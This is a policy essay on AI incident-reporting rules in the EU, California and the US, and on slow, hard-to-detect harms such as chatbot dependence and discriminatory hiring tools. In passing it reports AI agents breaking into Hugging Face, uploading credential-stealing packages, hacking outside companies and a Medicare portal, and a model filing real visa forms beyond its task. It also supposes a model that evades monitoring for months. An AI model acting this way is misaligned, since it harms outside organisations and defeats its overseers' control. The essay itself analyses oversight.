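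A second dispute concerns whether the act covers models in testing. It generally applies to models on the EU market and exempts research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have argued this exemption means the act doesn't cover the summer's incidents. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on July 9, during the episode. Since the definition includes indirect causes, LawAI thinks Sol's involvement was enough to require a report, which would then have to describe the internal model too. The argument is ingenious, but a reporting duty shouldn't depend on whether a released model was also involved.

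Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three outside organisations during testing. In October, the AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission was still assessing their replies in early December and could open formal proceedings that month or in January. A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

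### What OpenAI did not report

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. This was two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office.

In both incidents, agents interfered with an outside service that programmers around the world rely on. If the Commission's wider reading had clearly bound companies, OpenAI would have needed a reason to treat the two differently. Because the text was uncertain, it could report one and not the other without plainly breaking the law. LawAI suspects that this uncertainty partly explains why OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident. That is plausible but unproven, since OpenAI may also have thought the incident too minor to count as serious. In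 either case, the AI Office received no report on agents that were already attacking outsiders in May.

Companies that disclose incidents voluntarily have also been slow. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and acknowledged it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and only did so after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. By the end of November, no such breakout had clearly met the American states' definition.

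### Proposals to report the event itself

LawAI recommends that California make certain events reportable as soon as they occur, whether or not anyone is hurt. These are unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model getting around the limits its developer set, a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own, and any incident that damages critical infrastructure or interrupts its service. Developers would also have to report any death, serious injury or substantial property damage to which a model materially contributed, if the harm fell within a catastrophic-risk category such as biological weapons.

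The main advantage of this list is that an engineer can usually check it against records. An engineer can tell from a log that an agent entered another company's server, but would have to make a prediction to decide whether this "materially increased catastrophic risk". The Ninth Circuit objected to predictions when it ruled against California's climate-risk reports. A rule based on observable events is therefore clearer for companies and easier for the state to defend in court.

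Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law to force such disclosures, and eighteen days later, in August, OpenAI proposed a narrower change. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. The proposal would define a serious incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

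Another episode is a borderline case under all these definitions. Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

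The following comparison is an analysis of the proposals' wording, except that state officials have ruled on the first case under SB 53.

| Event | SB 53 now | OpenAI's proposal | LawAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agents upload packages that try to steal credentials | No | Probably | Probably |
| A spy copies unreleased weights, and nobody is hurt | No | No | Yes |
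| A model gets around its developer's controls but stays inside the company | Only if it deceives the developer and shows increased catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| A model submits real visa forms by mistake | No | No | Only if the developer considers it material |

OpenAI's version would have covered the incident that embarrassed the company. But it covers only harm to outsiders, so a developer could discover that its model had been evading monitoring for months without having to report it until the model attacked someone outside the company.

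### Near misses and unreleased models

A near miss in this category might be an agent trying to enter a hospital's network and failing because the hospital's defences hold. LawAI wants developers to report near misses and any other incident they consider materially relevant to public safety, public health or national security. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research institute GovAI, puts near misses first among its recommendations.

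The case for including near misses is strong for AI agents, because luck and the victim's defences can determine whether an attempt does harm. An agent that tries and fails to harm one hospital may have the same fault as an agent that succeeds at another. If the law covers only successful attempts, the developer can leave the fault in place until someone is harmed. The hospital evidence on near misses also supports including them.

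The clause about incidents that developers consider material is weaker. LawAI reasons that it creates no legal uncertainty, because a company knows its own opinion. But a company could avoid the duty by forming no opinion, or by deciding that the incident was not material. The clause also requires the company to tell the state that something is dangerous, and the Ninth Circuit blocked California's Design Code reports because they required opinions about harm. A state could reduce both problems by defining near misses as attempts stopped by someone else's defences or by the developer's last safeguard.

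Both organisations would also extend the reporting duty to models that nobody outside the company uses. LawAI would apply it to the developer, so a company large enough to fall under SB 53 would have to report qualifying incidents with any of its general-purpose models, whether released, internal or still in training. The present law covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. As training methods improve, models below that threshold will be able to do what only the largest can do now. The change would also end the argument over the size of OpenAI's internal model.

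A broader definition gives companies a reason not to look closely for incidents, since they can't report what they don't detect. LawAI's proposal would therefore also require them to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. The proposal would let the Office of Emergency Services add new categories by regulation, compel records and testimony, order a developer to investigate specific questions, and examine the systems with outside experts. Developers would have to preserve evidence for five years.

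These powers would address a weakness in the Hugging Face investigation, where the company under investigation chose the dates and the questions. GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and better ways of identifying which company's agent was responsible. Identification matters because a victim may see only an unfamiliar computer entering its network. If the developer's monitoring has also failed, neither side knows there is anything to report.

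### Executive Order N-9-26

Governor Gavin Newsom responded on September 18, 2026. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The recommendations were to include a new definition of critical safety incidents that covered "a range of loss-of-control incidents," including those that large developers had recently reported. The agency also had to consider placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories, having outsiders verify the companies' safety documents, and requiring a "kill switch" for the most capable models.

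The recommendations Governor Newsom released on November 18 would expand incident reporting and have the state, not each company, set baseline safety standards. They would also require independent testing throughout a model's development and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Another proposal would let the state cap the use of AI to design its successors.

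None of this has changed what a company must report. An executive order can't change a statute, so SB 53's definition remains in force until the legislature amends it. If agents from another Californian company broke into Hugging Face without hurting anyone, the company would probably not have to report it under the state's own reading.

In October the White House's AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of designing a process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. But Fischer and Presta note that no federal law clearly requires companies to report a breakout. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies a similar gap in Britain.

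### Too many reports

Reporting every evasion and near miss could overwhelm the regulator. If a developer runs a million agent tasks a month, and in one of every 2,000 an agent tries something its instructions forbid, that company alone would file 500 reports a month, most of them about trivial things such as an agent opening the wrong folder. Sidhu and colleagues warn that companies already face a similar problem, because staff have to check large volumes of automated alerts to separate real incidents from false alarms.

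The objection is a good argument against sending every event to the state in the same form, but a weaker one against covering near misses. A law could require a prompt report whenever an agent entered an outside system or someone copied the weights. For attempts that the developer's safeguards stopped, it could require only a quarterly count and descriptions of a few examples. Officials would still see whether the attempts were becoming more common. The law could also keep SB 53's exception for tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, but end it once a test affects anyone outside the company.

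### Exposing security weaknesses

A detailed incident report can help the next attacker, particularly if the victim hasn't yet fixed the flaw. SB 53 already limits this danger. According to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack, the public gets only a yearly summary of incidents, and the state must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

Confidential reporting answers most of the objection, but it can leave other developers unaware of weaknesses in their own systems. California may share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not with other developers, even if their systems have the same weakness. LawAI proposes sending confidential alerts to those developers and anonymised findings to everyone else. This would be a sensible compromise, since other developers need to know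 about the flaw but not which company it affected.

A secret file of weaknesses in the world's most capable AI systems would attract hackers. The state could reduce this risk by asking at first only for the date, the kind of event and the organisations it affected, and leaving the technical details with the developer until the victims have made repairs. The developer should immediately tell the victims everything they need to know, which is a separate duty from reporting to the state.

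### Self-incrimination

Companies also fear that a report will become evidence against them. Their constitutional objection is weak in the United States. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to incriminate themselves, but the Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that corporations have no such right. In *California v. Byers* (1971), it also upheld a law that required drivers to stop after an accident and give their names, even though doing so could help convict them. An engineer could still refuse to give testimony that would incriminate her, which would limit the state's proposed power to compel testimony.

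A victim could use a company's incident report in a lawsuit, and a state attorney general could use it to seek penalties. California's attorney general has already opened an investigation into the Hugging Face hack. Criminal liability is less likely for now, because the main federal law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, and nobody at the company may have intended that. But LawAI wants Congress to extend that law to developers who recklessly cause such access through their AI agents. If Congress did so, a candid report about ignored warnings could become the prosecution's strongest evidence, and companies would have more reason to keep their reports vague.

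The Code of Practice reassures companies slightly by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing. A safe harbour would go further and protect companies from some penalties if they report incidents, as American aviation does for pilots. GovAI recommends testing such arrangements. LawAI suggests a softer version for Europe, in which the AI Office would presume that a developer is acting in good faith if it reports all its incidents.

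A safe harbour would be too generous if reporting an incident erased liability for it, because a company could then run reckless tests and avoid liability by reporting promptly. The aviation programme prevents this by excluding crimes and deliberate violations. An AI law could similarly limit the protection by barring regulators from basing a fine on a timely report, while letting them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. Hugging Face could still sue for its losses, and a company that hid an incident would get no protection.

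Employees who report incidents need protection, because they may know about one that their managers have decided not to report. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but it defines an incident narrowly. An engineer who discovered in May that agents were attacking outside services could have told the state, but her employer could have replied, probably correctly, that the law did not require it to report the attacks.

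## Harms that incident reports tend to miss

Incident reports tend to miss harms that develop gradually, such as a lonely man's dependence on a chatbot. He may talk to it every night for a year, tell nobody, and see his friends a little less each month. The company can't find the moment he became dependent in its logs, as it could find the minute an AI agent entered another company's network. A law that requires companies to report events would therefore not cover his case.

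### Harm without an event

Dependence usually builds slowly and in private. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her death doesn't prove that the chatbot harmed her, but if it did, the people closest to her could not have reported the problem because they didn't know about it.

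Discrimination may be visible only in statistics. Suppose a hiring tool invites 15% of 1,000 men to an interview, but only 12% of 1,000 equally qualified women. At the men's rate, another 30 women would have had interviews, but none of the 880 women it rejected can tell whether she was one of the 30. The developer may not know about the gap either, unless it compares the results for men and women. Colorado's repealed AI act would not have required a report in that case, since developers had to report only the discrimination they had learned of.

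People can also lose privacy without noticing. Jiao and colleagues recount that in 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, took action against Amazon for keeping children's voice recordings after their parents had asked the company to delete them. The parents could not see whether Amazon had deleted the recordings.

Damage to public information is spread over so many people that no one person has much harm to report. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). Although the outlets could measure the traffic they lost, readers could not tell which stories they had missed as a result.

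### What reaches the news

Public incident databases are a poor remedy, because they depend heavily on journalists. In October 2026 Jiao and colleagues published an analysis of 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or could plausibly have done so. They took 1,143 from the OECD's incident monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two team members coded each incident independently and then settled their disagreements. For each incident they recorded at most one harm to the child, one harm to the wider population and one main cause. The coders agreed reasonably well about harms but less well about causes, so the findings on causes are provisional.

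| Main harm to the child | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Dignity and identity | 475 |
| Psychological | 409 |
| Autonomy | 135 |
| Physical | 85 |
| Privacy | 75 |
| Misinformation | 6 |
| Other | 34 |
| Too little information | 112 |

Sexualised images and sexual exploitation account for 447 of the incidents, a third of the total. These harms are grave, and they also produce pictures, identifiable victims and often a police investigation. Only 79 incidents were mainly about addiction or compulsive use. The coders found no cases of eroded trust in public information, although their scheme had a category for it. Jiao and colleagues warn that their counts reflect what gets reported, and that slow harms such as dependence and subtle persuasion are probably undercounted.

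Their coding of Sewell Setzer's suicide shows how the totals can leave out dependence. They coded harms by the reported outcome, so his case counts as a loss of life, and his months of attachment to a chatbot appear only under its cause. If he had lived but withdrawn from his friends, the case would probably never have been entered in a database.

Reporters prefer events that are sudden, alarming and easy to document, and these databases rely mostly on English-language sources. A rise in recorded incidents may therefore reflect more harm from AI or more press interest in it.

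### What companies tell investors

We might expect companies to know about harms that reporters miss. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose "material" risks, those that a reasonable investor would consider important. In November 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether these disclosures cover the harm that AI systems do to other people.

They collected 9,001 incidents from the same three databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, sorted the incidents and the relevant passages of the filings into 24 types of risk, and a smaller model and human coders checked samples of its work. For the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after, the researchers checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk. The test was lenient, because a general warning that AI can make mistakes would count as disclosing the risk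 of a specific mistake.

In 950 cases, half the total, the company did not disclose the type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered 67% of the 796 system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of the 169 incidents that damaged public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. One of those incidents was the Turkish outlets' loss of traffic, which Google's parent company, Alphabet, never covered, though its filings did cover the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die.

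The gap is larger than chance would produce. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, 29% of the harms to society matched an earlier disclosure, compared with 1% in the actual data. The gap has also persisted over time. Filings missed 68% of all incidents in 2022 but only 26% in the first half of 2026, while they have missed 96% of harms to society since 2024.

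Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies' disclosures focus on harms that could cost them money. Someone who suffers discrimination or a privacy breach may be able to sue, but nobody can sue over a general decline in the quality of news. This explanation is plausible, though the researchers saw only the filings, not the costs. Their results also suggest that companies can change, since filings missed 85% of incidents involving stereotypes and abusive content about groups before 2024 but only 3% afterwards.

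These findings concern documents written for investors, so they don't show how well a law on incident reporting would work. Still, companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, which suggests that they volunteer little. The study also leaves out companies without stock-market filings, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Because both this study and the one on children started from public databases, neither can estimate how many harms went unrecorded.

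### Three lists of harms

A legislator who wants to cover more of these harms could use an existing list. The OECD's list includes only actual harms, while the AI Incident Database also includes alleged harms and near misses. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separates tangible harm, which must involve observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It also separates harms that have occurred from those that may yet occur.

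The same event can be classified differently depending on the list. Suppose Gemini's message frightened the student but did no lasting damage. The classifications below are based on an analysis of the three definitions, not on rulings by the organisations.

| Organisation | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | A hazard, not an incident | The message could have led to harm, but a brief fright probably isn't harm to health |
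| AI Incident Database | An incident | Someone alleges harm, and near misses count too |
| CSET | An intangible harm | Nobody could observe an injury |

CSET's scheme has the clearest place for slow harms. The Turkish outlets' lost income could count as tangible harm and the damage to press freedom as intangible harm. A category does not help anyone find the cases, though. The AI Incident Database uses several schemes, including CSET's, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

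Which harms get reported also depends on the questions on the form. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's draft template covers harm to users, while the OECD's covers harm to a wider range of people. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool is not its user, so a form limited to users would miss that harm. CSET also proposes asking how often a harm occurs, which suits harms that matter mainly because they are common.

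### Ten thousand injuries and no report

Suppose a billion people use a chatbot for a year, and it seriously injures one in every 100,000. That is 10,000 people, far more than the 50 in the American states' definition of catastrophic risk. But the definition requires a single incident, so the company could say that it had 10,000 incidents with one victim each, and that it doesn't have to report any of them as a catastrophe.

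The injuries would also be hard to detect. Suppose 200 in every 100,000 people go to hospital with the same condition in an ordinary year. Among a billion users, the chatbot would raise the number of patients from 2,000,000 to 2,010,000. A doctor who treated 200 of these patients would see, on average, about one whom the chatbot had injured, and would not be able to tell which one.

Even a good statistical study could miss the increase. Researchers comparing users with otherwise identical non-users would need more than 300 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. But if all the injuries occurred among the 10 million heaviest users, their rate would be 300 per 100,000 instead of 200, and about 40,000 people in each group would be enough. A law that requires rates should therefore require them separately by age and by hours of use, because an injury can be almost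 as hard to detect in an overall rate as in individual records.

OpenAI's figures on teenagers don't measure how the heaviest users are doing. In October 2026 the company said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours in a row, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average is reassuring about most teenagers, but if ChatGPT had 10 million teenage users, 2% of them would be 200,000 people.

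### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

The best-known published rates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated how many weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of three problems. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users that month, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, so even small percentages represent many people.

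| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The numbers can't be added up, because some people showed more than one sign. They count signs, not injuries, and they don't show that ChatGPT caused any of the distress. Many of these people would have been suicidal even without it, and talking to it may have helped some of them.

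These cases are also hard to detect. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of them. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are planning suicide, and a detector finds 800 of them but wrongly flags 700 other users. The company would report 1,500 people, or 0.15% of users, when the true rate was 0.1%. Almost half of those flagged would be false alarms, and the detector would have missed 200 people in danger.

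Two later OpenAI updates gave no new rates. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) said that ChatGPT had passed 900 million weekly users. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) explained that some dangers become clear only when a system connects separate conversations. A count based on one conversation at a time would miss these, so the 2025 figures may have been too low in that respect.

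OpenAI also warned in 2025 that later measurements might not be comparable. A company that improves its detector will find more people in distress even if the actual number hasn't changed. A regulator could deal with this by requiring the company to run the old and new methods on the same sample whenever it changes them. But OpenAI published its estimates voluntarily, so it chose what to measure and doesn't have to produce new estimates.

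### California's count of crisis referrals

From July 2027, California's SB 243 will require companion chatbot companies to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The reports will go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention and cover very private conversations without identifying anyone. Companies can count their own referrals fairly easily.

But a low count can mean either that few users are suicidal or that the chatbot fails to detect those who are.

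| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Users who express suicidal thoughts | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share whom the app detects | 90% | 30% |
| Referrals, if each detected user gets one | 1,800 | 600 |

App B looks safer because it fails to refer 1,400 people. The count can also mislead because it rises when an app gains users, when one person triggers the same message 20 times, or when a nervous company sends the crisis number to anyone who mentions being sad. The state could correct for some of this by asking for the number of active users and the number of different people referred. It would still need to know how many people should have received a referral and didn't, and a company can't learn that from the detector that missed them.

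Outside tests can help find these harms. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to parents' accounts. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but the parents' accounts received no alerts. OpenAI replied that a new link can take hours to become active, so most of the tests may have ended too soon. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked long enough, according to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

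A dozen or so accounts can reveal a fault but can't show how common it is. OpenAI could largely settle the argument by publishing how long alerts take and how often they fail. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* lists both as unknown to the public.

### Samples, researchers and complaints

An auditor can look for missed cases by reading conversations that the company's detector did not flag. A random sample would contain mostly harmless requests, such as homework help and recipes, so the auditor should include extra conversations from heavy users and extra conversations that the detector almost flagged, then adjust the totals to correct for the oversampling.

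Auditors need different samples for other harms. To find discrimination, the auditor could send a hiring tool pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. To check privacy, the auditor could ask the company to delete a set of recordings and then search its storage for them. Damage to public information is harder to sample because people disagree about what good information looks like. An auditor could still measure how much traffic a search engine sends to different news outlets before and after a change, and leave others to judge the result.

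Researchers with access to company data can investigate questions the company has not asked. The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before it surveyed more than 4,000 of them and ran a month-long trial with MIT. But such access can cause the loss of privacy that a regulator wants to prevent. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information even from data companies have tried to anonymise. A safer arrangement would let researchers run their analysis on the company's computers and take away only the totals.

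Complaints can reveal private harms that samples miss, but only if someone recognises the harm. The lonely man may like his chatbot too much to complain, though his sister might complain for him. The women whom the hiring tool rejected may not know that software made the decision. Complaints are most useful when many people report the same thing at around the same time. If 50 parents describe the same change in a chatbot during the week after an update, a regulator has good reason to ask what the update did.

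Some evidence suggests that publishing rates of harm changes what companies do. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, according to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. But the result may not carry over to chatbots, because unhealthy attachments are much harder to count than broken legs.

### A broad list of harms or a narrow one

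In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems in health, transport and digital security. They concluded that mandatory reports on AI should at first cover only clearly defined, severe events. Broader rules can bring in so many minor reports that officials have trouble finding the serious ones. Under their plan, users and others could report lesser harms voluntarily.

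A rough calculation supports their concern about volume. Suppose a law required a report for every user who showed heightened attachment to a chatbot, and OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million such users a week was right. If an official spent ten minutes on each report, the work would take 200,000 hours a week, which is the full-time work of 5,000 people. The US government's AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for the whole of 2024. Companies would also disagree about what counts as "heightened", so officials could not reliably compare the reports they did read.

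Some harms look trivial one at a time but are severe in total, and a list of severe events would never reveal them. This is the best argument for making companies report every incident, however minor, as Dixon and Frase and other supporters of a broad list want. But it overestimates what more reports would achieve. Even if a company filed 880 rejection letters with the state, someone would still have to compare the rejection rates for women and men to see that its hiring tool discriminates.

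Gailmard and colleagues would let officials expand the list of reportable harms as they learn more, and they point out that California has amended its data breach law to cover new kinds of sensitive data, such as biometric identifiers. This works well for harms that someone notices but badly for slow and private ones, because officials would be waiting for evidence that reports limited to the narrow list don't contain. Voluntary reports would supply some of it, though Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary systems often suffer from under-reporting. Measuring the yearly rate of a few suspected harms in a sample would give officials a reason to expand the list or leave it alone.
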